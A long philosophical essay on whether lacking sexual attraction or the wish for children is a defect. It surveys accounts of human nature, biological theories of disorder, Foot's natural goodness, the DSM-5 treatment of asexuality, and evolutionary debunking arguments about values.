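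Genetic differences can alter how strongly a mechanism responds. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that all humans share a mechanism for aggression but that some people have a "shorter fuse", much as everyone has a stomach but stomachs differ in size and acidity. On this view, the man probably has the same basic design for sexual attraction as other people, but his threshold is so high that nobody triggers it, or something disturbed the mechanism's development. They also warn that promoting reproduction is a very different standard from promoting happiness or health. A mechanism could fail to promote reproduction without making his life any worse.

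The comparison with organs fits the wish for children less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* points out that claims about shared psychology are usually much more specific than the claim that everyone has a stomach. It would be safer to say that all humans are capable of desire than that they all want a baby.

In *On Human Nature*, the philosopher David Hull (1986) argued that the members of a species need not all share any trait. Species evolve by natural selection, which requires variation. If every living human happened to share a trait, this would be largely an accident, and anyone who based ethics on it would be relying on "historical happenstance". Biologists who share Hull's view assign an organism to a species by its descent. A person with human parents is therefore human, whatever they want and whether or not they have children. Hull also asked why people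 must be essentially the same to have human rights.

Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, agrees that no set of traits defines humans, but argues that Hull's objections do not affect a more modest idea, that human nature consists of the traits most humans have because of how their species evolved. A description of it would resemble an entry in a field guide to birds. Almost everyone believes that water is wet, but that belief would not be included because people learn it from experience.

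Sexual attraction easily qualifies as part of human nature in Machery's sense, so the man lacks part of human nature. The wish for children qualifies only if evolution explains why it is common, and the evidence for a separate evolved wish is weak. Machery adds that there is nothing wrong with lacking a trait that belongs to human nature, and that human nature can change. In one of his examples, dark skin stopped being part of human nature once human skin colour varied, but this didn't make anyone less human.

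Machery considers the objection that his account describes human nature in name only, because it neither defines humans nor determines what a normal human is like. He accepts both points, but thinks it is still informative to say that a trait is common and that evolution explains it. That seems right, but because he accepts both points, his account can show only that the man is unusual.

Ramsey, in *Human Nature*, rejects sorting traits into those that belong to human nature and those that don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed in 2013 that human nature consists of widespread causal connections, such as the one between suffering abuse as a child and later being aggressive towards one's own children. On that view, if some circumstances reliably lead people not to want children, that connection is part of human nature.

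### How "humans want children" can be true

"Adults in Michigan want children" is probably true as a statistical generalisation, although more than a fifth of those surveyed in 2021 were childfree. We can't infer from this whether the exceptions have a defect. Left-handed people, for example, are also a minority, and being left-handed is not a defect.

The American philosopher Michael Thompson thinks many sentences about living things are not statistical. *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* (Millum, 2006) explains that, in Thompson's view, "the cat has four legs" describes a form of life and does not mean that all or even most cats have four legs. Similarly, "human beings have 32 teeth" can be true although many people have fewer. Thompson thinks we can still infer defects from such sentences. If the cat has four legs and a cat called Tiddles has three, then Tiddles is defective in that respect.

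It is hard to know whether "humans want children" is a sentence of this kind. If it is, a childfree person seems to have a defect. But someone could just as well propose "humans want sex and care for the children who result", which also describes how people have typically reproduced. A childfree woman who enjoys sex and would look after a baby if she had one is no exception to that. Millum complains that Thompson gives no serious account of how to find out which of these sentences are true. Other critics suspect that Thompson is relying on folk biology, the everyday habit of crediting each species with an inner essence. People think about races and genders the same way, and are often wrong.

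### When is a missing drive a dysfunction?

Two influential accounts of disorder try to answer this question with biology. In one, published in 1977, the American philosopher Christopher Boorse defined disease as a state in which some part or process of an organism contributes less to survival and reproduction than is typical for its species, sex and age group. An eight-year-old girl who feels no sexual desire is therefore healthy. A forty-year-old man who has never felt attraction probably has a dysfunction by this definition, even if he is content, because attraction usually helps men of his age to reproduce.

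However, Boorse did not think that a dysfunction must be bad for the person or require treatment. By his definition, the contraceptive pill causes a dysfunction when it stops ovulation, and women take it because they want this effect.

Boorse's account is less clear about people who want sex but not children. Where couples use contraception, wanting a child makes them more likely to have one, so the wish might have a function in his sense even if selection never favoured it. But Boorse also has to say how far below average a function must fall to count as diseased. It would be odd to call the wish typical of adults, and its absence a disease, in a population where more than a fifth of adults lack it.

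Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of social work and psychiatry, proposed in 1992 that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction. A mechanism must fail to do what natural selection favoured it for, and the failure must harm the person by the standards of their culture. If selection never produced a mechanism for wanting children, a childfree woman has no disorder on this account, because no such mechanism has failed. A celibate priest has no disorder either, since his desire works as it does in other men and he chooses not to act on it. The priest also has no disorder on Boorse's account.

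For the man of forty, the first condition is plausible but unproven, because nobody has identified a mechanism that has failed. In a small laboratory study published in 2011, the psychologists Lori Brotto and Morag Yule found that asexual women's bodies responded to an erotic film much as other women's did. If that holds generally, physical arousal works normally in asexual people, and any failure must lie in whatever directs arousal towards a person.

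The second condition makes the diagnosis depend on where he lives. In a village where unmarried adults have no standing, people may consider his life badly deprived, while people in a large city may see no harm in it. Wakefield could reply that harm often depends on circumstances, since difficulty in learning to read matters only in societies that use writing. But someone who struggles to read usually loses things they themselves want, such as a job or the pleasure of books. The man mainly loses other people's approval, which the villagers could restore by changing their attitude.

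### Foot's natural norms

Boorse and Wakefield were defining medical terms and did not claim that a healthy person is a better one. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), however, the British philosopher Philippa Foot argued that we judge people to be morally good or bad in the same way as we judge plants and animals to be good or defective members of their species. In her view, a person is good if they have the virtues that humans need, just as a cactus is good if it has the healthy flesh that cacti need.

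Foot used Thompson's sentences about forms of life, but saw that counting every departure from them as a defect would include too much. A heart makes a thumping sound, but a silent heart that pumped blood would still be a good heart. A blue tit without the blue patch on its head can live as other blue tits do. She therefore counted the lack of a feature as a defect only if the feature serves a function, which in plants and animals means that it ultimately contributes to development, self-maintenance or reproduction.

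Reproduction is on that list, and she considered the inability to reproduce a defect in a human being. But she denied that this makes choosing childlessness or celibacy defective, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good."

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* explains the reasoning behind this exemption. Foot held that other animals go for good things they see, whereas humans go for what they *see as* good. Humans can therefore choose well or badly in a way other animals can't, and we have to judge their choices by their reasons. Someone might have no children to be free to nurse the sick or look after a disabled brother, and justice may sometimes require giving up having a family.

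### Is the exemption principled?

Foot applied the same exemption to survival, though she counted self-maintenance as a function too. One of her examples is a farm boy from the Sudetenland who accepted execution because he refused to serve in the SS. She thought his choice was rational and good. If good reasons can outweigh staying alive, they can presumably outweigh having children.

Animals that leave necessary work to others are a harder case for Foot. As Levy (2009) explains, she thought that something is wrong with a wolf that eats without joining the hunt and with a honeybee that doesn't dance to show the others where food is, even if neither suffers for it. These judgements depend on a behaviour's general role in the life of the species, so the judgement still applies to the bee even if the hive can manage without its dance. A critic could say that people who have no children similarly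 rely on other people's children to look after them in old age.

Foot could answer that the wolf takes a share without doing its part, while people can contribute to the next generation without being parents, by paying for schools, teaching, or looking after nieces and nephews. This answer works for most people, but it seems to allow criticism of someone who has no children and contributes in no other way. Foot could accept this, because the fault would be unfairness, and a parent could be unfair too.

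The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse has a similar theory that stays closer to biology. She lists four ends for social animals: survival, the continuance of the species, pleasure and freedom from pain, and the working of the group. Humans flourish by acting on good reasons, provided that they still foster these ends. One person's choice not to have children hardly affects the continuance of the species, though the species would end if everyone had a trait that led them to choose the same. But a wish to be a full-time cellist would also be disastrous if all adults had it, because everyone would starve. A more sensible test is whether people can live well together when some of them have the trait.

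Millum rejects the account of function that underlies Foot's theory. Like Wakefield, he thinks a trait's function is whatever selection favoured it for. If Foot accepted this, she could no longer claim that virtue is what makes humans function well, because selection is unlikely to have made people as virtuous as possible. For example, a man who fathers many children by lying to women may be doing what selection favoured. Foot and Thompson reply that they are describing how a species lives now, not how it evolved.

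The exemption makes Foot's position less vulnerable to this objection but weakens her comparison with plants. Once reasons can outweigh survival and reproduction, we can't work out what is good for people just by observing what keeps the species going. We also have to decide which reasons are good, and that is an ethical question. The exemption is principled because it follows from her view of human choice, but she can't also claim that we can learn how to live from biology alone. Her defenders accept this and say she never meant to derive ethics from a morally neutral account of survival and reproduction.

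Some philosophers, including Edward Feser, argue that sex not meant to produce children is wrong because it misuses a natural faculty. *Natural Goodness, Sex, and the Perverted Faculty Argument* (2021) draws on the philosophers Philippa Foot and Peter Geach to reply that what is naturally good depends on the species, so the purpose of mating in other animals doesn't settle what makes sex good for humans.

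Foot's exemption covers choices, but the man of forty did not choose to feel no attraction. As far as anyone knows he can father a child, so he doesn't clearly have the defect she recognised, the inability to reproduce. If she had also counted missing desire as a defect, it would have been a matter of luck, like infertility or poor eyesight, and she reserved moral blame for defects of the will.

### Asexuality and the diagnosis of low desire

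Psychiatrists have to decide whether a lack of interest in sex is a disorder when someone asks for help with it. The fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5 (2013), lists hypoactive sexual desire disorder in men and sexual interest/arousal disorder in women. Both generally require that the problem has lasted about six months and causes the person significant distress. The previous edition accepted "interpersonal difficulty" as an alternative to distress, so an asexual woman who was content could have been diagnosed because her husband was unhappy.

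DSM-5 also explicitly excludes asexual people from the diagnosis. A clinician should not diagnose the disorder in a woman whose lifelong lack of desire is better explained by her identifying as asexual, and a similar exclusion applies to men.

Brotto and Yule later reviewed the evidence on whether asexuality is a mental disorder, a sexual dysfunction or a sexual orientation. According to Psychology Today's *Asexuality Is a Sexual Orientation, Not a Sexual Dysfunction*, they found that it met most of the criteria for an orientation. Asexual people report having always felt this way, and they show little motivation for sex even when they have partners. They also differ statistically from other people in handedness and in how many older brothers they have. Brotto and Yule found no good evidence that trauma causes asexuality, and they attributed the higher anxiety that some studies found among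 asexual people mainly to prejudice.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. If asexuality is defined as never having felt attraction, asexual people's lifelong lack of attraction follows from the definition and is not a finding. Larger studies have since found no link between asexuality and having older brothers. Brotto and Yule acknowledged that the evidence for asexuality being stable is also limited. In one study, 25 adolescents reported no attraction, but their later answers were only weakly consistent with this. Brotto and Yule concluded that there was "modest support" for calling asexuality an orientation. Brotto sounds more certain in an article from the Brotto Lab, where she calls it "a unique sexual orientation" that needs no treatment.

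Her main reason for saying that asexuality is not a dysfunction is that asexual people are not distressed by their lack of attraction and do not want to feel any. But researchers have recruited many of their asexual participants through online communities, where people have often come to accept being asexual. Someone who has never felt attraction and is miserable about it may go to a clinic instead and receive a diagnosis. Asexual participants and diagnosed patients would then differ in distress partly because of how people end up in each group.

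Distress is also poor evidence that a mechanism has failed, though it is more useful for deciding whether to offer someone help. American psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder in 1973, but until 1987 their manual kept a diagnosis for people whose homosexuality distressed them. Many of those people were distressed because others despised them. Conversely, a man whose sexual desire disappears because of a pituitary tumour may not mind, although the tumour is dangerous.

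The exclusion in DSM-5 protects people who call themselves asexual from unwanted treatment, but it makes the diagnosis depend on whether a person uses that label. Suppose two women have never felt sexual desire and are both distressed because they think they must be ill. One reads about asexuality and recognises herself in it, while the other has never heard of it. Under the manual's wording, only the second can receive the diagnosis. A clinician could tell her about asexuality and see whether she is still distressed. If she is, and would like to feel desire, it is reasonable to help her look for a cause, even though nobody yet knows of a reliable way to create attraction in someone who has never felt it.

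## Does a value's evolutionary origin give a reason to keep it or drop it?

A clinician can help a patient who wants to feel sexual desire, and need not believe that people ought to feel it. Some people think evolution shows how we ought to live, but they reach opposite conclusions. If selection made parents love their children, one person may conclude that everybody should want children, while another may conclude that parental love is only a way to spread genes and deserves no special respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* traces this confidence in biology to the early years of sociobiology, when the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested temporarily taking ethics out of the hands of philosophers.

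### From "selection favoured it" to "we ought to want it"

The Scottish philosopher David Hume identified the problem with the first inference more than a century before Darwin published his theory. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that writers on morality went from saying how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining how one followed from the other. Even if selection favoured a wish for children, it follows that you ought to want them only if you add a premise such as "people ought to want whatever selection favoured".

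That premise is hard to accept, because anyone who uses it to recommend parenthood must also use it to recommend treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, mentions this deep human tendency. Selection could easily have favoured it, but many people reject it on reflection.

The premise is not true by definition, because "good" does not mean "favoured by selection". The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued against definitions of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If this one were correct, asking "Selection favoured it, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, and it clearly isn't. Moore's argument is weaker against someone who claims to have *discovered* that goodness is some natural property, because people could once sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, and it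 is. But nobody has found evidence that goodness is the same thing as having been favoured by selection.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, notes that the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid put special trust in beliefs that people form naturally, before anyone teaches them. This trust makes sense if a good and all-knowing God designed human nature, but much less sense if natural selection did, because selection favours whatever leaves more descendants.

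The best remaining argument that a value's origin matters starts from what people themselves want. Street describes a proposal by the philosopher Peter Railton that what is good for a person is, roughly, what they would want themselves to want if they knew all the facts. Evolution could then provide evidence about what is good for someone. Suppose a man of thirty cannot decide whether to have a child. If selection has given nearly everyone a capacity for tenderness towards babies, he has some reason to expect he would love the child and be glad of it. But his reason for having a child would be this future love, and that reason would be equally good if tenderness had some other origin. The argument also gives no reason for having a child to a woman who would still not want one if she knew everything about what her life with a child would be like.

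### Can an origin discredit a belief?

Rejecting a view because of what caused it is usually a mistake, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Kahane gives the example of a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, a critic would still have to find something wrong with Marx's reasons.

Yet the cause of a belief sometimes matters to whether it is justified. Someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin has no justification for the belief, because the toss has no connection with the truth. Kahane gives such "debunking" arguments a general form. If a process that does not track the truth explains why a person holds a belief, and the person has no other support for it, the belief is unjustified. He thinks these arguments matter most in ethics, where people often run out of reasons and have to rely on intuition.

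An evolutionary explanation of a widely shared moral belief can remove the support that agreement seemed to provide, but it does not give a reason to think the belief false. Suppose Ann thinks it 50 per cent likely that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and then learns that almost everyone believes this. If such wide agreement were nineteen times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds would rise from 1:1 to 19:1, and she should be 95 per cent confident. But if selection would have made people agree whether or not the claim is true, the odds stay at 1:1, and she should remain 50 per cent confident.

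These arguments also apply only to beliefs, such as the belief that everyone has a duty to have children. A woman's longing for a baby is not a claim that could be mistaken.

### Street's dilemma

Street aims her argument at realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone values, even after reflection. A realist might say that cruelty would still be wrong if everybody had thought it over carefully and approved of it. The argument has five steps:

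1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which value judgements people make.
2. Realists must either deny or assert that this influence is related to the independent truths about value.
3. If they deny it, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken.
4. If they assert it, they must say that selection favoured people who could grasp these truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
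5. Realism therefore cannot give an acceptable account of how evolution and value are related.

For the first step, Street compares common judgements with rare ones. Most people think they have a reason to help someone who has helped them, and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Almost nobody thinks that being helped is a reason to do harm in return. The common judgements are the ones that would have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

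Street doubts that anyone inherits a full judgement such as "one ought to help those who help you". She thinks selection acted on "basic evaluative tendencies", such as the unreflective pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and that these tendencies influenced our judgements. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel a strong urge to kill other men's children, and women might not resent them for it. People's considered moral judgements would presumably be different too.

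The third step rests on an analogy. Someone who sets out for Bermuda but lets the wind and tides steer the boat will get there only by extraordinary luck. If selection pushed people's values in directions unrelated to the truth, those values would be correct only by similar luck.

Realists may instead argue that selection favoured people who saw what was truly valuable, much as it favoured animals that noticed fires and predators. Street replies that it is obvious how noticing a predator keeps an animal alive, but not how grasping an independent moral truth would. Her simpler explanation is that parents who felt they ought to care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants. This explanation does not depend on the judgement being true. It also accounts for tendencies that many people now reject, such as bias against outsiders, and for why nobody thinks that an object's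 being purple is a reason to scream at it.

Street concludes that people should give up realism, not their values. If what is valuable depends on what people value, or would value after reflection, their values don't need to match an independent truth, so there is no coincidence to explain.

### Joyce's argument about morality

The philosopher Richard Joyce reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He compares moral beliefs to a belief, produced by a pill, about whether Napoleon won at Waterloo. Someone who learns that the pill is their only source should stop trusting the belief until they find evidence, though it may be true. Joyce argues that our moral beliefs are in a similar position, because biologists explain why humans evolved a moral sense without assuming that anything was actually right or wrong in the ancestral environment.

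Street avoids scepticism by making morality depend on people's attitudes. Joyce rejects this approach because, as Kahane explains, he thinks moral claims are by their meaning claims about what binds people whatever they want. On his view, claims without that feature would not be about morality. But he accepts that people have other reasons, based on their own desires, and that these may include reasons to keep morality as a useful fiction.

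The difference matters to a childfree woman whose aunt calls her selfish. Joyce's argument would undermine the aunt's belief that her niece has a duty to have children, and also the niece's belief that she has a moral right to refuse. It would not undermine the niece's reason for refusing, which is that she doesn't want children.

### What if survival is good?

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, defends realism by explaining why people's beliefs about value would match independent truths even though neither produces the other. Two clocks can show the same time because one person set them both. Enoch suggests a similar explanation for the match between beliefs and truths, which assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures disposed to stay alive, and those that can make judgements will tend to judge that whatever helps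 them survive is good. These judgements will often be true, although selection did not favour them for being true.

Enoch needs only a rough match, which reflection could then improve. Even if reproductive success were also somewhat good, it wouldn't follow that everyone should have children, because many other things are good and nobody can pursue them all. However, selection doesn't favour survival in general. A male lion, for example, may gain offspring by killing another male's cubs. Enoch therefore has to treat some evolved tendencies as distortions.

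The main objection is that he assumes what is in doubt. Selection would have led us to think survival is good whether or not it is, so a debunker will not accept that belief as a premise. In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Locke criticise the now dominant family of replies, which hold that realists do not have to show that moral facts explain our moral beliefs or are explained by them.

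### Can reflection correct evolved tendencies?

Realists may say that people have used reason to correct their inherited biases, for instance by extending concern to foreigners. Street accepts that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But in her view we can only test some value judgements against others, so if selection distorted them all, the judgements we use to make corrections are distorted too.

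Street is right that reflection has to start from some values. But people can sometimes correct errors with imperfect tools, as a detective does by comparing unreliable witnesses. This works if the witnesses err in different ways and at least some of them saw what happened. In the case of values, Street asks why we should think that any of our intuitions reflect an independent truth.

Realists can draw a more hopeful comparison with mathematics. Our ancestors needed only to count and compare, but people who inherited their abilities have proved many theorems about prime numbers. Perhaps reason can also discover truths about value that made no difference to survival. But mathematicians can check one another's proofs, while disagreements about value often end in conflicting intuitions. When people extend their concern to foreigners, a realist will call it a discovery, but Street can say they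 are making their values more consistent.

### How far does the doubt spread?

Some philosophers want to debunk only the intuitions they reject. Many people think it is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Joshua Greene suggests that selection gave us a strong aversion to close-range violence but not to killing indirectly, which is too recent to have shaped our instincts. He and Peter Singer infer that we should disregard the intuition against pushing. Disregarding it favours utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being.

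Kahane objects that the argument applies more widely. Greene is uneasy about ignoring distant children merely because evolution left people less sensitive to suffering far away. But evolution also explains why people care about children nearby, so an egoist could use the same argument against helping anyone. And since selection surely made people care about themselves, the argument applies just as much to egoism.

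Utilitarians also cannot avoid this problem by saying that selection favoured concern for relatives and partners but not for everyone. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. If the counting is pointless, counting all the grass in the world is no better. Similarly, if caring about one's family has no justification, extending the same care to all humanity does not provide one. *Evolution and impartiality* (Kahane 2014) criticises a later argument by Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek against partiality. Kahane argues that if their argument succeeds, it also undermines the belief that suffering is bad, without which utilitarians have little reason to help anyone.

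Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that debunkers must choose between two standards. The stricter one requires us to give up any belief that we can't support independently of the beliefs in question. But we can check our eyes only against our other senses, and if we set all the senses aside, we also lose the evidence for evolution. This standard therefore leads to doubt about everything, even without any claims about evolution.

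The milder standard requires us to give up a belief only if we have good reason to think it mistaken. Debunkers then have to show that the beliefs selection favoured differ from the true ones. They could cite racism, since suspicion of people who look different may have been adaptive, but this example assumes that racism is wrong, which is itself a moral belief. If debunkers may rely on that belief, realists may rely on the belief that pain is bad, and can then point out that selection favoured a true belief.

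Joyce's pill seems to be a counterexample, since we can distrust a belief caused by the pill without knowing who won at Waterloo. Vavova could answer that we know enough about pills and battles to think that such a belief would not depend on who won. Someone who may assume nothing about morality cannot tell whether selection is more like a pill or a teacher. Katzke (2024), in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, defends Street and denies that her argument must lead to scepticism about everything. The milder standard seems better, and by that standard the evolutionary evidence has not shown that our values in general are mistaken. An evolutionary origin still gives us less reason to trust an intuition that has no other support.

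### Do people who reject reproduction refute Street?

Even if selection has heavily influenced our values, a monk can value celibacy and millions of people can decide against having children. None of the six common judgements Street lists is that people ought to reproduce. The closest one is about what parents owe to children they already have. A childfree woman may accept all six, return favours, and run into traffic to save her sister's son. Street also says that people can notice an evolved tendency, disavow it and fight it, as the monk does with his sexual desire.

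Street's premise would be hard to defend if people in most societies praised those who harmed their relatives or helpers. The survey of 60 societies by Curry and colleagues found no such pattern. However, learning could also explain that result, since a group that punished helpfulness would probably not last long. The twin studies of children's values suggest that Street underestimates how much genes contribute to differences in considered values, though they measured how children ranked broad values and not whether they accepted a particular judgement.

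*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* assumes that the debunker's explanation must involve natural selection, because this distinguishes the challenge from traditional scepticism. Kahane thinks that values that spread by chance, through genetic drift, would be even less trustworthy. He is right about chance, but his point doesn't apply to values people learned, because people can learn true things as well as false ones.

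Culture and circumstances can change considered values quickly, as the recent rise in the childfree share of American nonparents shows. Kahane therefore suggests that we might reduce our confidence in each belief in proportion to evolution's influence on it. But the belief that parents should protect their babies would then lose more support than the belief that a life without children can be good, even though few people hold any belief more confidently than the first. The second belief would also be open to doubt, since people may have picked it up from their friends without thinking about it.

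### Rebelling against the genes

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as machines built by genes but denied that people must therefore serve their genes' interests. The book ends: "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." Genes influence how a brain develops, but they act far too slowly to direct it from moment to moment, so the brain has to make its own decisions. In a note to the 1989 edition, Dawkins wrote that people rebel in a small way whenever they use contraception.

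People can obviously act in ways they know will reduce their fitness. Calling this a rebellion against their genes is a metaphor, because genes have no wishes and give no orders.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed the idea in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), using a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose you want to sleep in a freezing capsule for several centuries, and you build a robot to move the capsule out of danger and find energy for it. You can't foresee every threat, so you have to let the robot form its own plans and goals, which may eventually conflict with keeping you safe. Stanovich compares humans to the robot and our genes to the sleeper in the capsule.

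What is good for a person usually also helps their genes spread, as when fear keeps someone away from a cliff. Stanovich thinks the two are most likely to conflict when people act on fast, automatic responses, which are more closely tied to what helped genes spread. Slower reasoning lets people consider their lives as a whole, so a married man who is attracted to a colleague can ask whether acting on the attraction would serve the goals he endorses on reflection. Stanovich thinks people should examine values they have absorbed from their culture in the same way, because an idea can also spread without benefiting the people who hold it. On this view, a woman who wants five children because her church praises large families should consider where that wish came from, as should a man who wants none because his friends make fun of parents.

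One objection is that the motives for rebelling also evolved. If a woman gives up having children to become an astronomer, her curiosity and wish for recognition probably helped her ancestors reproduce. But a motive's aim can differ from the reason it evolved, which is why people can want sex without wanting pregnancy. She can act against her genetic interests even if all her motives evolved, as long as they can conflict and she can compare them.

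Stanovich borrows the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of the growth of knowledge to rebuilding a ship at sea. Sailors can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Similarly, the astronomer can use her love of her work to question a wish for children, and later use her affection for her nephews to question how much she works. This answers the objection to rebellion, but it doesn't help the realist with Street's dilemma, because people can revise their values this way without getting any closer to independent truths about what is valuable.

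There is also no merit in reducing one's fitness. The Efe smokers who damaged their chances of marriage were no freer or wiser for it. A father who gets up at three in the morning to comfort his baby is doing what selection favoured, and if he is glad on reflection to be that kind of father, he has no reason to resist the impulse.
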